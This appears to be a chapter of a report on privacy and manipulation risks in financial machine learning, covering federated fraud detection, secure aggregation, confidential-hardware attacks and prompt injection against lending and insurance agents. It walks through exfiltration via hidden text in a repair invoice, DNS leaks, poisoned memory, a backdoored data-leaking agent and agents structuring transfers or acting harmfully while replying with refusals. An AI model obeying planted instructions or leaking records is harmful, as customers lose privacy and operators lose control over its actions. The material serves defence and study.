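Differential privacy limits what a result reveals, but it doesn't hide the records from whoever computes the result. This matters when several organisations want to learn from data that none will hand over, as when banks try to detect money laundering. Panth and Nigam (2026), in *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection*, note that launderers spread transactions over dozens of banks so that no single bank can see the whole pattern.

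Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,500 institutions, has tested federated learning as a way around this for payment fraud. Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024) describe the design in *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech*. Swift sends each bank a copy of its model for spotting unusual payments. Each bank trains the copy on its own transactions and returns only the changes to the weights. A central server averages the changes, and the banks receive the improved model.

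Swift (2025) reported that 13 institutions had trained a shared model on ten million artificial transactions. The model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. However, artificial fraud may be easier to find than real fraud, and Swift was still planning its tests on real payments. *Keep Compliance in a Pseudonymous World* (2026) cites some evidence from real data, a project with five Japanese banks in which shared training found fraud that the banks had missed locally.

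The design shares knowledge of what fraud looks like, but each bank still applies the model to its own payments and can't follow money through other banks. *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) points out that the sending and receiving banks both already record a payment's amount, time and currency. Each lacks context, such as how many other accounts the recipient deals with. Sharing that context may improve detection, but also reveals more about customers.

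#### What an update reveals

A server that can read a bank's update may be able to recover the bank's records, even if the transactions never leave the bank. In the toy model, suppose a bank trains on one borrower and sends the gradient (−0.69, −0.276, −1.38). Dividing the second and third numbers by the first gives 0.4 and 2, the borrower's debt ratio and years in the job. Clipping wouldn't help, because it shrinks all three numbers by the same factor. Recovering records from updates in this way is called gradient inversion. It gets harder when an update combines many borrowers, but TimberStrike, described in the previous section, shows that shared trees can also reveal another hospital's records.

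Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server. Suppose banks A, B and C want to change one weight by 0.30, −0.10 and 0.10. Each pair of banks agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 5.2, A and C on 1.7, and B and C on −3.1. The server receives

- from A: 0.30 + 5.2 + 1.7 = 7.20
- from B: −0.10 − 5.2 − 3.1 = −8.40
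- from C: 0.10 − 1.7 + 3.1 = 1.50

These add up to 0.30, the correct total, because the random numbers cancel. Each message on its own looks random. If a bank loses its connection partway through, its partners' random numbers no longer cancel, so a practical system needs a way to repair the total. In simulations with ten banks, Panth and Nigam's version recovered the total with 99% fidelity when a fifth of the banks dropped out.

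The total can still reveal an individual bank's update. If only two banks take part, each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. With 13 banks, 12 would have to work together to learn the remaining bank's update.

Encrypted computation can hide even the total from the server. Under homomorphic encryption, the server computes on encrypted numbers it cannot read. In the Paillier scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum. The server returns an encrypted total that only someone with the key can read, so the banks must keep the key from the server. *DPxFin* (2026) describes an earlier laundering detector that used homomorphic encryption with boosted trees. Homomorphic encryption is slow, however. Panth and Nigam estimate, by extrapolating from smaller tests, that their masking scheme would be about 34 times faster than Paillier at large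 scale.

#### What the finished model reveals

None of this protects customers from attacks on the finished model, which goes to every bank. Each bank then has white-box access and can run membership inference with as many queries as it likes. To defend against this, the banks also need differential privacy.

*Differentially Private Secure Multi-Party Computation for Federated Learning in Financial Applications* (Byrd and Polychroniadou, 2020) explains why differential privacy and secure multi-party computation work well together. If the server can read each update, every bank has to add enough noise to protect its customers on its own. If ten banks each add noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of √10 ≈ 3.16. If secure aggregation hides the separate updates, each bank needs to add noise with a standard deviation of only 0.316, which gives the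 total a standard deviation of 1. The protection is weaker if some banks collude, since they can subtract their own share of the noise.

*Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) reviews work in which shared XGBoost models were nearly as accurate as one trained on all the data in one place, but lost some accuracy as the privacy budget tightened. Explanations also need protection. If a bank explains a private model's score by comparing a payment with averages from its real records, the model's privacy guarantee doesn't cover the explanation, because those averages come from the original data.

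The methods therefore answer different threats in Swift's case:

| Method | Who can't see what | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Other banks and the server can't see a bank's transactions | Records, through the bank's updates |
| Secure aggregation | The server can't see one bank's update | The total, and one bank's update if all the others collude |
| Homomorphic encryption | A server without the key can't see the updates or the total | Whatever the key holder decrypts |
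| Confidential hardware | The server's operator can't see what the server is computing | Data and keys, to someone who tampers with the machine |
| Differential privacy | Users of the model can learn little about any one record | Facts about customers in general |

### Attacks on confidential hardware

Swift's design also runs the central server inside confidential hardware, the same kind of sealed processor used by the grant-auditing scheme in the section on copying models. The hardware encrypts its memory and provides an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. The banks can use the attestation to check that the server only averages their updates and doesn't store them.

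In 2025, researchers broke this protection with cheap devices called interposers, which sit between a memory chip and its slot and record the encrypted data that passes through. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) put the cost of the devices used in the first two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, at $50 to $1,000. Those attacks worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. A third attack, TEE.fail, extended the method to DDR5 and so to the latest processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that the attacker builds a dictionary that matches encrypted values to the original ones. This works for data with few possible values, because the same value at the same place in memory always encrypts to the same result.

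According to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine and control of the core of its operating system, after which the attack takes three minutes. A remote fraudster can't get that access, but a technician at the data centre might. Keysight notes that the hardware makers' threat models had always excluded physical attacks. The makers can fairly point to that exclusion, but many customers pay for confidential hardware so that they don't have to trust the people who run the data centre.

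The damage can spread beyond one machine, because an attacker who extracts the signing keys can forge attestations. The banks might then send their updates to an unprotected computer, and their checks would still pass. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, which many AI systems run on. Forged attestations would also defeat the grant-auditing scheme.

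Swift's design would still have some protection if the banks mask their updates before sending them, because an intruder inside the server would find only masked numbers and their total. Banks that rely on the hardware alone lack this second layer, so they should at least ask who can physically reach the server.

### Evasion and poisoning

None of these methods stops evasion. If the lender had trained the toy model with differential privacy, its three weights would be slightly different, but the applicant who writes "six years" instead of two would still get a better score. Encryption doesn't help either, since the system would encrypt the false figure, compute on it correctly and return an approval.

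Differential privacy gives some protection against poisoning, because limiting one person's influence also limits the influence of one forged record. It does little against the ring with 60 starter loans. At *ε* = 1, the limit for 60 records together is a factor of e^60, or about 10^26, which is too large to matter in practice.

Secure aggregation can make poisoning harder to detect. If bank A sends a change of 3,000 instead of 0.30, the server can't pick out the false update, because every masked message looks random. The server also can't use the usual remedy of discarding updates that differ too much from the rest, because it would have to see each update. The banks could instead require a cryptographic proof that each update is within a set size, which would stop a change of 3,000 but not a small one in the wrong direction.

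Federated learning may help someone get a fraudulent payment through. With 13 banks taking part, an employee or intruder at any of them could copy the model and test altered payments on it without the other banks seeing.

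## Text that manipulates a language model's assessment

The evasion attacks described earlier change the numbers a scoring model receives. If a lender or insurer also uses a language model, the wording of a document can change the result too, sometimes without changing any facts about the applicant.

Language models are usually used in risk assessment to process documents. A model can summarise them, compare a claimant's account of an accident with the repair estimate, or copy a supplier's safety data into a compliance form. An agent can also approve a loan or pay a claim. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 38% of mortgage lenders used some form of AI in 2024, and that 63% of those lenders relied on outside suppliers for tools that classify documents, underwrite loans or score risk.

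### Instructions and evidence in one text

A language model reads its operator's instructions and the applicant's documents as one stream of text. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical prompt, which contains the recruiter's instructions, a job advertisement and ten résumés. Only labels such as "Candidate A" show where an applicant's words begin.

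Developers train models to give more weight to the operator's part of the text, but this learned behaviour can fail. Adding a sentence that tells the model to ignore part of its input doesn't reliably help. Agarwal and colleagues gave four small open models 8,373 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's neighbourhood. One version of the prompt stated that neighbourhood must not influence the decision, but this did not consistently reduce the gap in refusals between white and minority neighbourhoods, and some of the anti-bias prompts widened it. Larger models may follow such an instruction better, but the applications in this test were not written to mislead the model.

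An attacker can write to the model directly, for instance in the chat window where an insurer's AI agent takes claims, and might say that a manager has already approved the payment. An attacker can also put an instruction in a document that the model will read later, perhaps in white type on a white page so that people don't notice it. Researchers call this second method indirect prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't write to the model directly.

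An applicant might try to persuade a language model without giving it an instruction, for example by adding a line of praise for their own reliability that gives the lender no new facts. A filter that looks for commands won't detect this, and it is difficult to forbid because honest people often praise themselves in cover letters.

### FinVault's 31 financial workflows

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed test of these attacks on financial agents. It includes 31 simulated workflows, such as approving personal loans, reviewing insurance claims and checking international transfers. In each one, an agent uses tools to look up records and change a database.

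The workflows contain 107 weaknesses, modelled on real regulatory cases, that could lead the agent to break a rule. In 37 of them the agent breaches a regulation or company policy, in 30 it approves something fraudulent, and in 19 it bypasses a permission check. The rest involve leaked information (13) or hiding a violation from auditors (8). For each weakness, the team prepared eight attacks using different techniques (856 in total) and one legitimate request to test for false alarms.

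Yang and colleagues judged success mainly by what the agent did to the database. If a tool reports a credit limit of 500,000 and the agent then approves a larger loan, the attack has succeeded, whatever the agent writes in its reply. This is a better test than reading the reply because the two can conflict. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built with two popular toolkits frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused the request in writing.

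In one FinVault case, an attacker posed as a colleague and asked the agent to finish approving a 1.5 million yuan loan for a customer who earned 15,000 yuan a month. The agent checked the request against the credit limit and refused. In another, the attacker described a request as a system test, and the agent split a transfer of 1 million into ten parts, which evades the rules on reporting large transfers.

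The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and, in the last column, the percentage of weaknesses that at least one of the eight attacks opened.

| Model | All attacks | Lending | Insurance | Weaknesses opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0 | 41.3 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3 | 28.8 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o | 37.6 | 26.1 | 50.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.6 | 23.9 | 56.2 | 76.6 |
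| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1 | 12.0 | 36.6 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6 | 15.2 | 26.8 | 55.1 |
| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 23.6 | 12.5 | 11.6 | 53.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5 | 9.2 | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 20.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 26.2 |

Attackers opened at least a fifth of the weaknesses even against the two most resistant models, because opening a weakness takes only one successful technique out of eight. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 63 of the 856 attacks succeeded, and they opened 22 weaknesses. Fewer attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 (57), but they opened more weaknesses (28).

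The 63 successful attacks on Sonnet were concentrated, with about three for each weakness they exploited. If they had been spread at random, they would have exploited nearly half of the weaknesses. The model probably failed to apply particular rules, however the attack was worded. An operator can therefore test each workflow and close the ones that fail.

Yang and colleagues attribute the lower rates in lending to its explicit rules, such as numerical limits, and the higher rates in insurance to its exceptions and urgent claims. This explanation is plausible, but their data may not support it. An appendix lists the review of insurance claims under credit, and its four "insurance" workflows are supply-chain credit, the valuation of wealth products, the collection of online loans and the sale of trust products. The published rates seem to follow this grouping. The 41.3% rate for lending equals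 76 successes in the 184 attacks that the appendix lists under credit. The main text's count of lending weaknesses implies 200 attacks, and no whole number of successes out of 200 gives 41.3%. The 65.2% rate for insurance may therefore not cover any insurance work.

The comparison of techniques doesn't depend on these labels. Giving the agent a role or presenting the request as hypothetical generally worked better than encoding the request in a format such as Base64. Forged system notices that claimed to override the agent's instructions succeeded 64.5% of the time against Qwen3-Max and 3.7% against Haiku. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the Claude models' firmer separation between the operator's instructions and the user's words. The Claude models were also more likely to ask for clarification than to act on an ambiguous request.

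Every attack in FinVault was a message from a user, so the results show what a dishonest employee or a customer in a chat window could do. They don't measure the effect of instructions hidden in a payslip or an invoice. Newer models have also replaced the ones FinVault tested.

### What a persistent attacker achieves

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a public competition that tested hidden instructions on a much larger scale. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

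Each participant controlled part of one outside source, such as an email or a web page, that an agent would read while working for a user. The participant's text had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep the agent's final reply from showing that anything was wrong. Like the user in these tests, a loan officer who reads only the agent's summary could miss such an attack.

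Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a 0.5% rate can be a risk, because an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts. At 8.5%, eight attempts would be enough. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so the participants did not seem to be running out of ideas. By the end, they had succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

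Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are easy to attack and others are very hard. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported on another Gray Swan benchmark, which used stronger attacks. A single attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time in ten attempts and 63% of the time in 100. If the attempts had been independent, those rates would have been 38% and 99%.

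An attack's success depends on both the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

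A borrower can't submit the same loan application 139 times without attracting notice, but many lenders use commercial language models that anyone can rent, so an attacker can practise on the same model through an ordinary account. The attacker won't know the lender's exact prompt, which makes the attack harder. Participants in the competition saw the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper limit for attacks of this kind.

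Attackers can also practise on a model other than the one they are targeting. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks, those that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A fraudster could therefore sell one such text to many applicants, who would only need to paste it into their documents.

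### Models released since July 2026

Newer models resist hidden instructions much better than older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) reports no successful attack on browser agents in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8, to 2.0% for Opus 5. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

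OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's own tests, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports a test by Gray Swan, which tried 1,810 attacks from its earlier 2026 competitions. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0%. The two tests used different attacks, but a lender who saw only the 99.79% figure would expect attackers to succeed far less often than Gray Swan estimated. The Opus 5 and Astra results also come from different sets of attacks, so they don't show which model is safer.

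The attacks in Gray Swan's test of Astra predate the model. New attacks written for Astra may succeed more often, just as a stronger evasion attack broke the loan model that had withstood an older one. A zero success rate in one test also doesn't guarantee the same result in another. No attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 in its coding test, but VentureBeat reported that in a later test of its successor, Opus 4.8, an attacker that adapted its attempts succeeded on 7.03% of single tries in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards.

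It isn't clear whether attackers do better by writing to a model directly or by hiding text in what it reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks in direct messages better than attacks through tools and outside content. Chen and colleagues found the reverse for Claude Code and for agents built with OpenAI's toolkit. An insurer whose agent chats with claimants and reads their documents has to test both routes.

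In May 2026, shortly before these releases, Chen and colleagues also reported what a determined attacker could do. Their software searched for the most effective attack on each target, in 14 areas of work. About a quarter of the attacks succeeded against even the most robust agent. Simulated payment and shopping services were less vulnerable than email and calendars, which suggests that agents act more cautiously when money is obviously involved. The weakness in email matters for lenders, whose agents may well work mostly with email.

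### When many applicants use the same trick

Most tests have one attacker, but Baxi and colleagues studied what happens when applicants compete. They had a language model rank ten invented candidates for an IT support job. Some résumés contained an added sentence that either praised the candidate or told the model to rank that candidate first, without giving any new qualification.

When all ten candidates had equal experience and only one used manipulative text, praise alone raised that candidate by an average of 4.2 places in DeepSeek-V3.2's ranking. In GPT-4o-mini's ranking, praise gained only 0.6 places, but an instruction gained 2.4. The gain shrank as more candidates used such text, and with DeepSeek it had almost disappeared once about eight of the ten did.

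Much of this decline follows from arithmetic. Ten equal candidates have an average rank of 5.5. If the added sentence always worked, a single user would gain 4.5 places by rising to first. Five users would share the top five places and gain 2.5 each on average, and ten would gain nothing. The trick can still harm candidates who don't use it, even when it barely benefits those who do. If nine candidates use it, the honest one drops from an average rank of 5.5 to last. Baxi and colleagues measured the gains of those who added text and left the effect on everyone else to later work.

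Differences in candidates' quality gave only partial protection against this manipulation. In a second pool, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had five years. Adding an instruction to a less experienced candidate's résumé raised that candidate by an average of 6.5 places with DeepSeek and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. If DeepSeek otherwise ranked all the more experienced candidates first, the less experienced ones would average eighth place, so a gain of 6.5 places would put one of them near the top.

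Competition is unlikely to cancel the effect in lending the same way. An employer has a fixed number of interviews, but a lender with a 20% risk cutoff approves everyone who scores below it. If a sentence lowers one applicant's estimated risk from 25% to 18%, it can do the same for a thousand others, and the lender makes a thousand loans it meant to refuse. It would notice when they began to default. If it then tightened the cutoff for everyone, some honest applicants would be refused, just as honest applicants lose out in the ranking.

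### Extracting fixed fields before scoring

The most useful design change is to stop the language model from making the assessment. Instead, it extracts a short list of fields from the documents, and a conventional scoring model receives only those fields. For the toy lender, the fields would be the debt ratio and the years in the current job. If the refused applicant submitted an employer's letter full of praise, the language model would still return 0.40 and 2, and the score would still be 31%, because no field records praise.

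This protects against persuasion and instructions to approve the loan, because the extractor can't approve anything. An attacker can still try to change a field. If a sentence in the letter makes the extractor write 6 instead of 2, the score falls to 17% and the lender approves the loan. The prompt injection is then an ordinary evasion attack, and the checks on altered applications apply to it.

False values are also the hardest attacks for extractors to resist. In November 2026, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (*When the Spec Sheet Lies*, 2026) tested five models on six document tasks, such as copying a supplier's compliance data into a fixed format. Of 3,000 attacks, 65.1% succeeded. The table shows the success rates of two kinds of attack on the two most robust models.

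| Attack | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to override the task | 0% | 30% |
| False value in place of a true one | 45% | 100% |

Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction works because it looks like normal use. People often tell a model that a figure is out of date and give it a new one, whereas an order to abandon the task stands out. Text added to the end of the prompt succeeded 73% of the time on average, compared with 57% for text hidden in the source document, so an applicant who controls only a document is somewhat less likely to succeed. The documents were synthetic, and the researchers counted an attack as successful when the planted text appeared in the output.

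Attacks on the other three models, which were small and open, succeeded 84% to 90% of the time. Some lenders may prefer such models because they can run them on their own computers and keep customers' documents in-house. That protects the records but could make the assessment easier to manipulate.

A required format helps only if ordinary software enforces it. In the same tests, attacks that told the model to depart from the format succeeded in 61% to 71% of cases, depending on the task, even though the format prohibited extra fields. A program that rejects any output with an unexpected field would stop these attacks. It can also reject a job tenure longer than the applicant's working life, or recompute the debt ratio from the payments and income. It should not accept a field for general comments, because the attacker could use a comment to manipulate another language model that reads it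 later.

Extraction loses evidence that doesn't fit in fields. A doctor may explain in a letter why a test result is misleading, or a claimant may describe a kind of accident that the form doesn't cover. In these cases an insurer can have a model summarise the text for a person, without letting the summary set the score.

### Checking claims at their source

Watson and colleagues conclude that such systems probably need several sources to compare. As with false statements on a form, a lender can use the employer or a payroll company as the second source and needs to check only the fields that decide the outcome.

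The contact details for verifying employment must come from somewhere other than the applicant's documents. If an employer's letter supplies the telephone number, a forger can answer the call. The check must also happen whatever the language model concludes, because otherwise a sentence claiming that someone has already verified the employment might prevent it.

An agent can also run a check and then ignore the result, as happens in many of FinVault's weaknesses. For example, a tool reports that a customer is on a blacklist, or that an invoice doesn't match the contract, and the attacker persuades the agent to proceed anyway. A program that issues loans should therefore refuse any amount above the limit, whoever requests it. Such restrictions are part of an agent's wider design, and they matter even more when an attacker uses the same techniques to steal records.

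### Guard models and human review

Another defence is a guard model, a separate model that checks each request and flags likely attacks. Yang and colleagues tested three on FinVault.

| Guard model | Attacks flagged | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.1% |

LLaMA Guard 3 flagged a larger share of the legitimate requests than of the attacks, so a flagged request was less likely to be an attack than an unflagged one. Both LLaMA models sorted requests by general safety categories, such as non-violent crime and privacy, and a polite request to finish approving a loan doesn't obviously fall into any of them. GPT-OSS-Safeguard used rules written for finance but still missed almost four attacks in five.

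Yang and colleagues consider LLaMA Guard 4 the most practical of the three, but it would still give reviewers too many false alarms. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims and 1% contain an attack. At its measured rates, the guard would flag 61 of the 100 attacks and about 2,960 of the 9,900 honest claims, so only one flagged claim in 50 would contain an attack. Reviewers would probably start to approve flagged claims without checking them properly, and they would never see the 39 attacks the guard missed. The false-alarm rates come from only 107 legitimate requests, and newer guards may do better, but any guard has this problem when attacks are rare.

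Insurers and lenders can improve how they choose cases for review. Baxi and colleagues recommend more human attention to borderline cases, because a small shift in the assessment is enough to change the outcome. A lender could also score each application with and without its free text, and send it to a person if the decision changes. This would catch persuasive text as well as hidden commands, and an honest applicant whose letter contains a relevant fact would get a human reader. Reviewers should also see a random sample of approvals, since a successful attack may leave nothing unusual to flag.

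The reviewer needs the original documents because a manipulated model can produce a summary that looks normal. Hidden text is easy to miss even in the original, but software can compare the words stored in a file with those visible on the page and highlight any that appear only in the file. Visible praise is harder to handle because it can sway a person as well as a model. A reviewer who looks at the confirmed figures and writes down a provisional decision before opening the applicant's letter can at least tell whether the letter added a fact or only made a better impression.

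## How AI agents can send records to outsiders

A hidden instruction can make an insurer's agent approve a bad claim or send customers' records to the attacker who wrote the instruction. Moving data out of a system to someone not entitled to it is called exfiltration. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password or an exposed database, because the agent already has permission to read the records.

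The software developer Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that meets three conditions:

- The agent can read private records.
- The agent reads text that an outsider controls.
- The agent can send something out.

A claims-handling agent will usually meet all three conditions because it needs policyholders' files, reads documents from claimants and garages, and has to write back to them.

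### From a repair invoice to an outbound request

Suppose an insurer's agent checks car-repair invoices. It can search the claims database and look up the prices of parts on suppliers' websites. A dishonest garage sends an invoice with an instruction in white text, and the theft goes as follows:

1. The claims system adds the invoice to the file and asks the agent to check it.
2. The agent reads the hidden text, mistakes it for part of the task, and searches the database for recent injury claims.
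3. The database returns names, addresses and medical notes, because the agent's login covers every claim.
4. The agent looks up a "part" on a website that the garage controls. It puts the records in the web address, where a part number would normally go.
5. The garage's server logs the address of every page that anyone requests, so the garage can read the records in its log.

The agent can then approve the invoice, and the claims handler sees nothing unusual. The newest models would usually ignore such text, but the garage can try again with its next invoice.

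Removing any one condition blocks this path. If the agent's login gave access only to the current claim, the search would return no other customers' records. If a separate extractor read the invoice and passed on only the parts, prices and date, the agent with the database login would never receive the instruction. If the agent couldn't contact outside websites, it might still collect the records, but they would stay inside the insurer's system.

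Willison trusts this approach more than filters that try to detect malicious text. Vendors often claim that their filters catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker only has to find one attack that the filter misses.

### Less obvious ways out

An agent may still be able to send records to outsiders after the insurer blocks its email and web access. If claims handlers read the agent's notes in a browser, a note can include an image stored on the garage's server. The browser requests the image as soon as the handler opens the note, and the image's address can contain the records. A link can send them the same way if the handler clicks on it. In January 2025, the security company Aim Labs reported a flaw of this kind, called EchoLeak, in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Willison (2025) wrote in June that a fix was available.

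An AI agent can leak data even when a firewall blocks its connection to a website, because its computer first looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). Whoever owns a domain can run the server that handles lookups for every name within it. If the agent's computer looks up a name that begins with a customer's account number, that server receives the number.

Search queries also leave the organisation. A large search engine won't pass them on to the garage, but a small price database could belong to anyone, including the garage. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, April 2026) showed that an agent with a planted backdoor can send stored session data to an attacker in what look like ordinary searches. The victim must first install a model that the attacker fine-tuned and give it access to both the stored data and outside services.

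Many agents save notes for later sessions, which gives records another route to outsiders. An instruction in one claimant's letter might make the agent save a false rule, such as a new address for medical reports. A later session, working on someone else's claim, might then follow it. Because one session may read the letter and another send the records, a security team that examines each session separately could miss the connection. Shared notes can also leak information without an attacker if the agent saves a fact from one customer's file and repeats it in another customer's chat. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) includes poisoned memory among four attacks on AI agents that research teams demonstrated within ten days in July.

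### Two flaws in Salesforce's agents

Salesforce sells software for keeping customer records, and its Agentforce platform lets companies build AI agents that work with those records. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found two ways to get records out of Agentforce, both starting from a public web form.

The security company Noma reported the earlier flaw, ForcedLeak, on July 28, 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). It affected organisations that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a form that lets anyone send an enquiry straight into a company's customer database. In Noma's demonstration, which Dataconomy (2025) describes, an employee asks the agent to process new enquiries. One of them contains a hidden instruction to send out a list of sales leads, and the agent follows it. Salesforce restricted which websites the agent could contact, but its approved list included a domain whose registration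 had expired. An attacker could have bought the domain and received the leads there.

By September 8, Salesforce had secured the domain again and begun enforcing a list of "Trusted URLs", according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. The company told Hackread that its patches prevent agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

Less than a year later, another security company, Zenity, got past that protection with an attack it called SalesBleed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes the attack, drawing on Zenity's own report. Zenity hid an instruction in an enquiry submitted through the same kind of form. When an agent processed the enquiry, the instruction made it look up company names and deal sizes and send them out through DNS, which the Trusted URLs check didn't catch. The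 attacker needed no login, and no employee had to click on anything. Zenity told Salesforce about the flaw in June 2026, and Salesforce fixed it on August 18. The researchers asked only for names and deal sizes, but they point out that the same tool can typically reach accounts and contacts too.

Noma's attack was a proof of concept, and none of these accounts of the two flaws reports a theft of real customer records. As with the debt-collection platform described earlier, the lack of reports doesn't prove that nobody stole any.

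Other platforms have had the same problem. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that the company Capsule Security found flaws involving public forms in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and that the two suppliers patched them. The entry describes the flaws as exploited in practice, but an AI generated the text, which may refer only to the researchers' own tests.

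### Permissions, destinations and approval

The simplest protection is to limit the agent's permissions to one case. When the claims system gives the agent a claim to check, it also issues a login that opens only that claim and expires when the work is done. The database enforces the limit, so the agent cannot open other claims even if a document instructs it to. *Conflux* (2026) proposes a similar principle, in which an agent's authority comes from the organisation's existing access-control system rather than the model's judgement.

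One claim can still contain private information about several people. A garage that manipulates the agent might get the injured driver's medical report, since the report is in the same file as the garage's invoice. The insurer should divide permissions by task as well, because the agent doesn't need medical notes to check the price of a bumper.

Narrow permissions should also prevent some accidents. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) reports that an assistant called Muse gave out strangers' bank balances in a chat about fishing during testing. An assistant whose login covers only the current user's accounts can't look up a stranger's balance, though it could still repeat one from a shared memory.

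A list of approved destinations limits where records can go. ForcedLeak shows that someone has to remove domains from the list when the company no longer controls them. SalesBleed shows that checking links in the agent's output isn't enough. Applying the list to all of the agent's network traffic, including DNS lookups, is safer because the computer then can't look up a domain that isn't on the list.

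An approved destination may be open to outsiders. Willison describes a tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The tool could read public comments and private projects and publish proposed changes, so it met all three conditions while sending data only to GitHub. An insurer that approves a document-sharing site has the same problem if the garage has an account there.

The insurer can also have a person approve outbound messages. *RTBAS*, an agent defence from 2025, asks the user for confirmation when its automatic screening can't establish that an action is safe, according to *PACE* (2026). As with the flagged claims in the previous section, approval works only if the requests are rare. Suppose the agent sends 1,000 messages a day, and 950 go to addresses the insurer has already verified for the relevant claim. If those go out automatically, a person has 50 to read. The reviewer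 should see the exact message and the full address, not the agent's summary.

### CaMeL

An organisation can also separate the model that reads outsiders' text from the model that chooses actions. In a design Willison proposed in 2023, a planning model starts with only the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads the documents but has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts a fact, the planning model receives a placeholder for it, never the text.

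For example, suppose a claims handler asks the agent to email a settlement letter to the address a claimant gave in their last message. The planner can write out the steps without reading the message: fetch it, have the quarantined model find the address, and send the letter there. An instruction hidden in the message can't add a step, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the agent would then send the letter there.

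Google DeepMind designed CaMeL to close this gap. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains that the planner writes its steps as a short program, which a special interpreter runs. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it, and anything derived from a value inherits its tags. The address in the example is therefore tagged as coming from an outsider's message. The interpreter checks the tags against the organisation's rules before each use of a tool. The insurer's rules might allow letters to verified addresses and require the handler's approval for any other.

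This is information-flow control: the system labels data, and the labels determine where the data may go.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in October on groups of agents that delegate work to one another. They made 949 attack attempts against each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against which 36.1% and 24.6% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL. Without it, no more than 2.1% succeeded against any of the other three models, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5.

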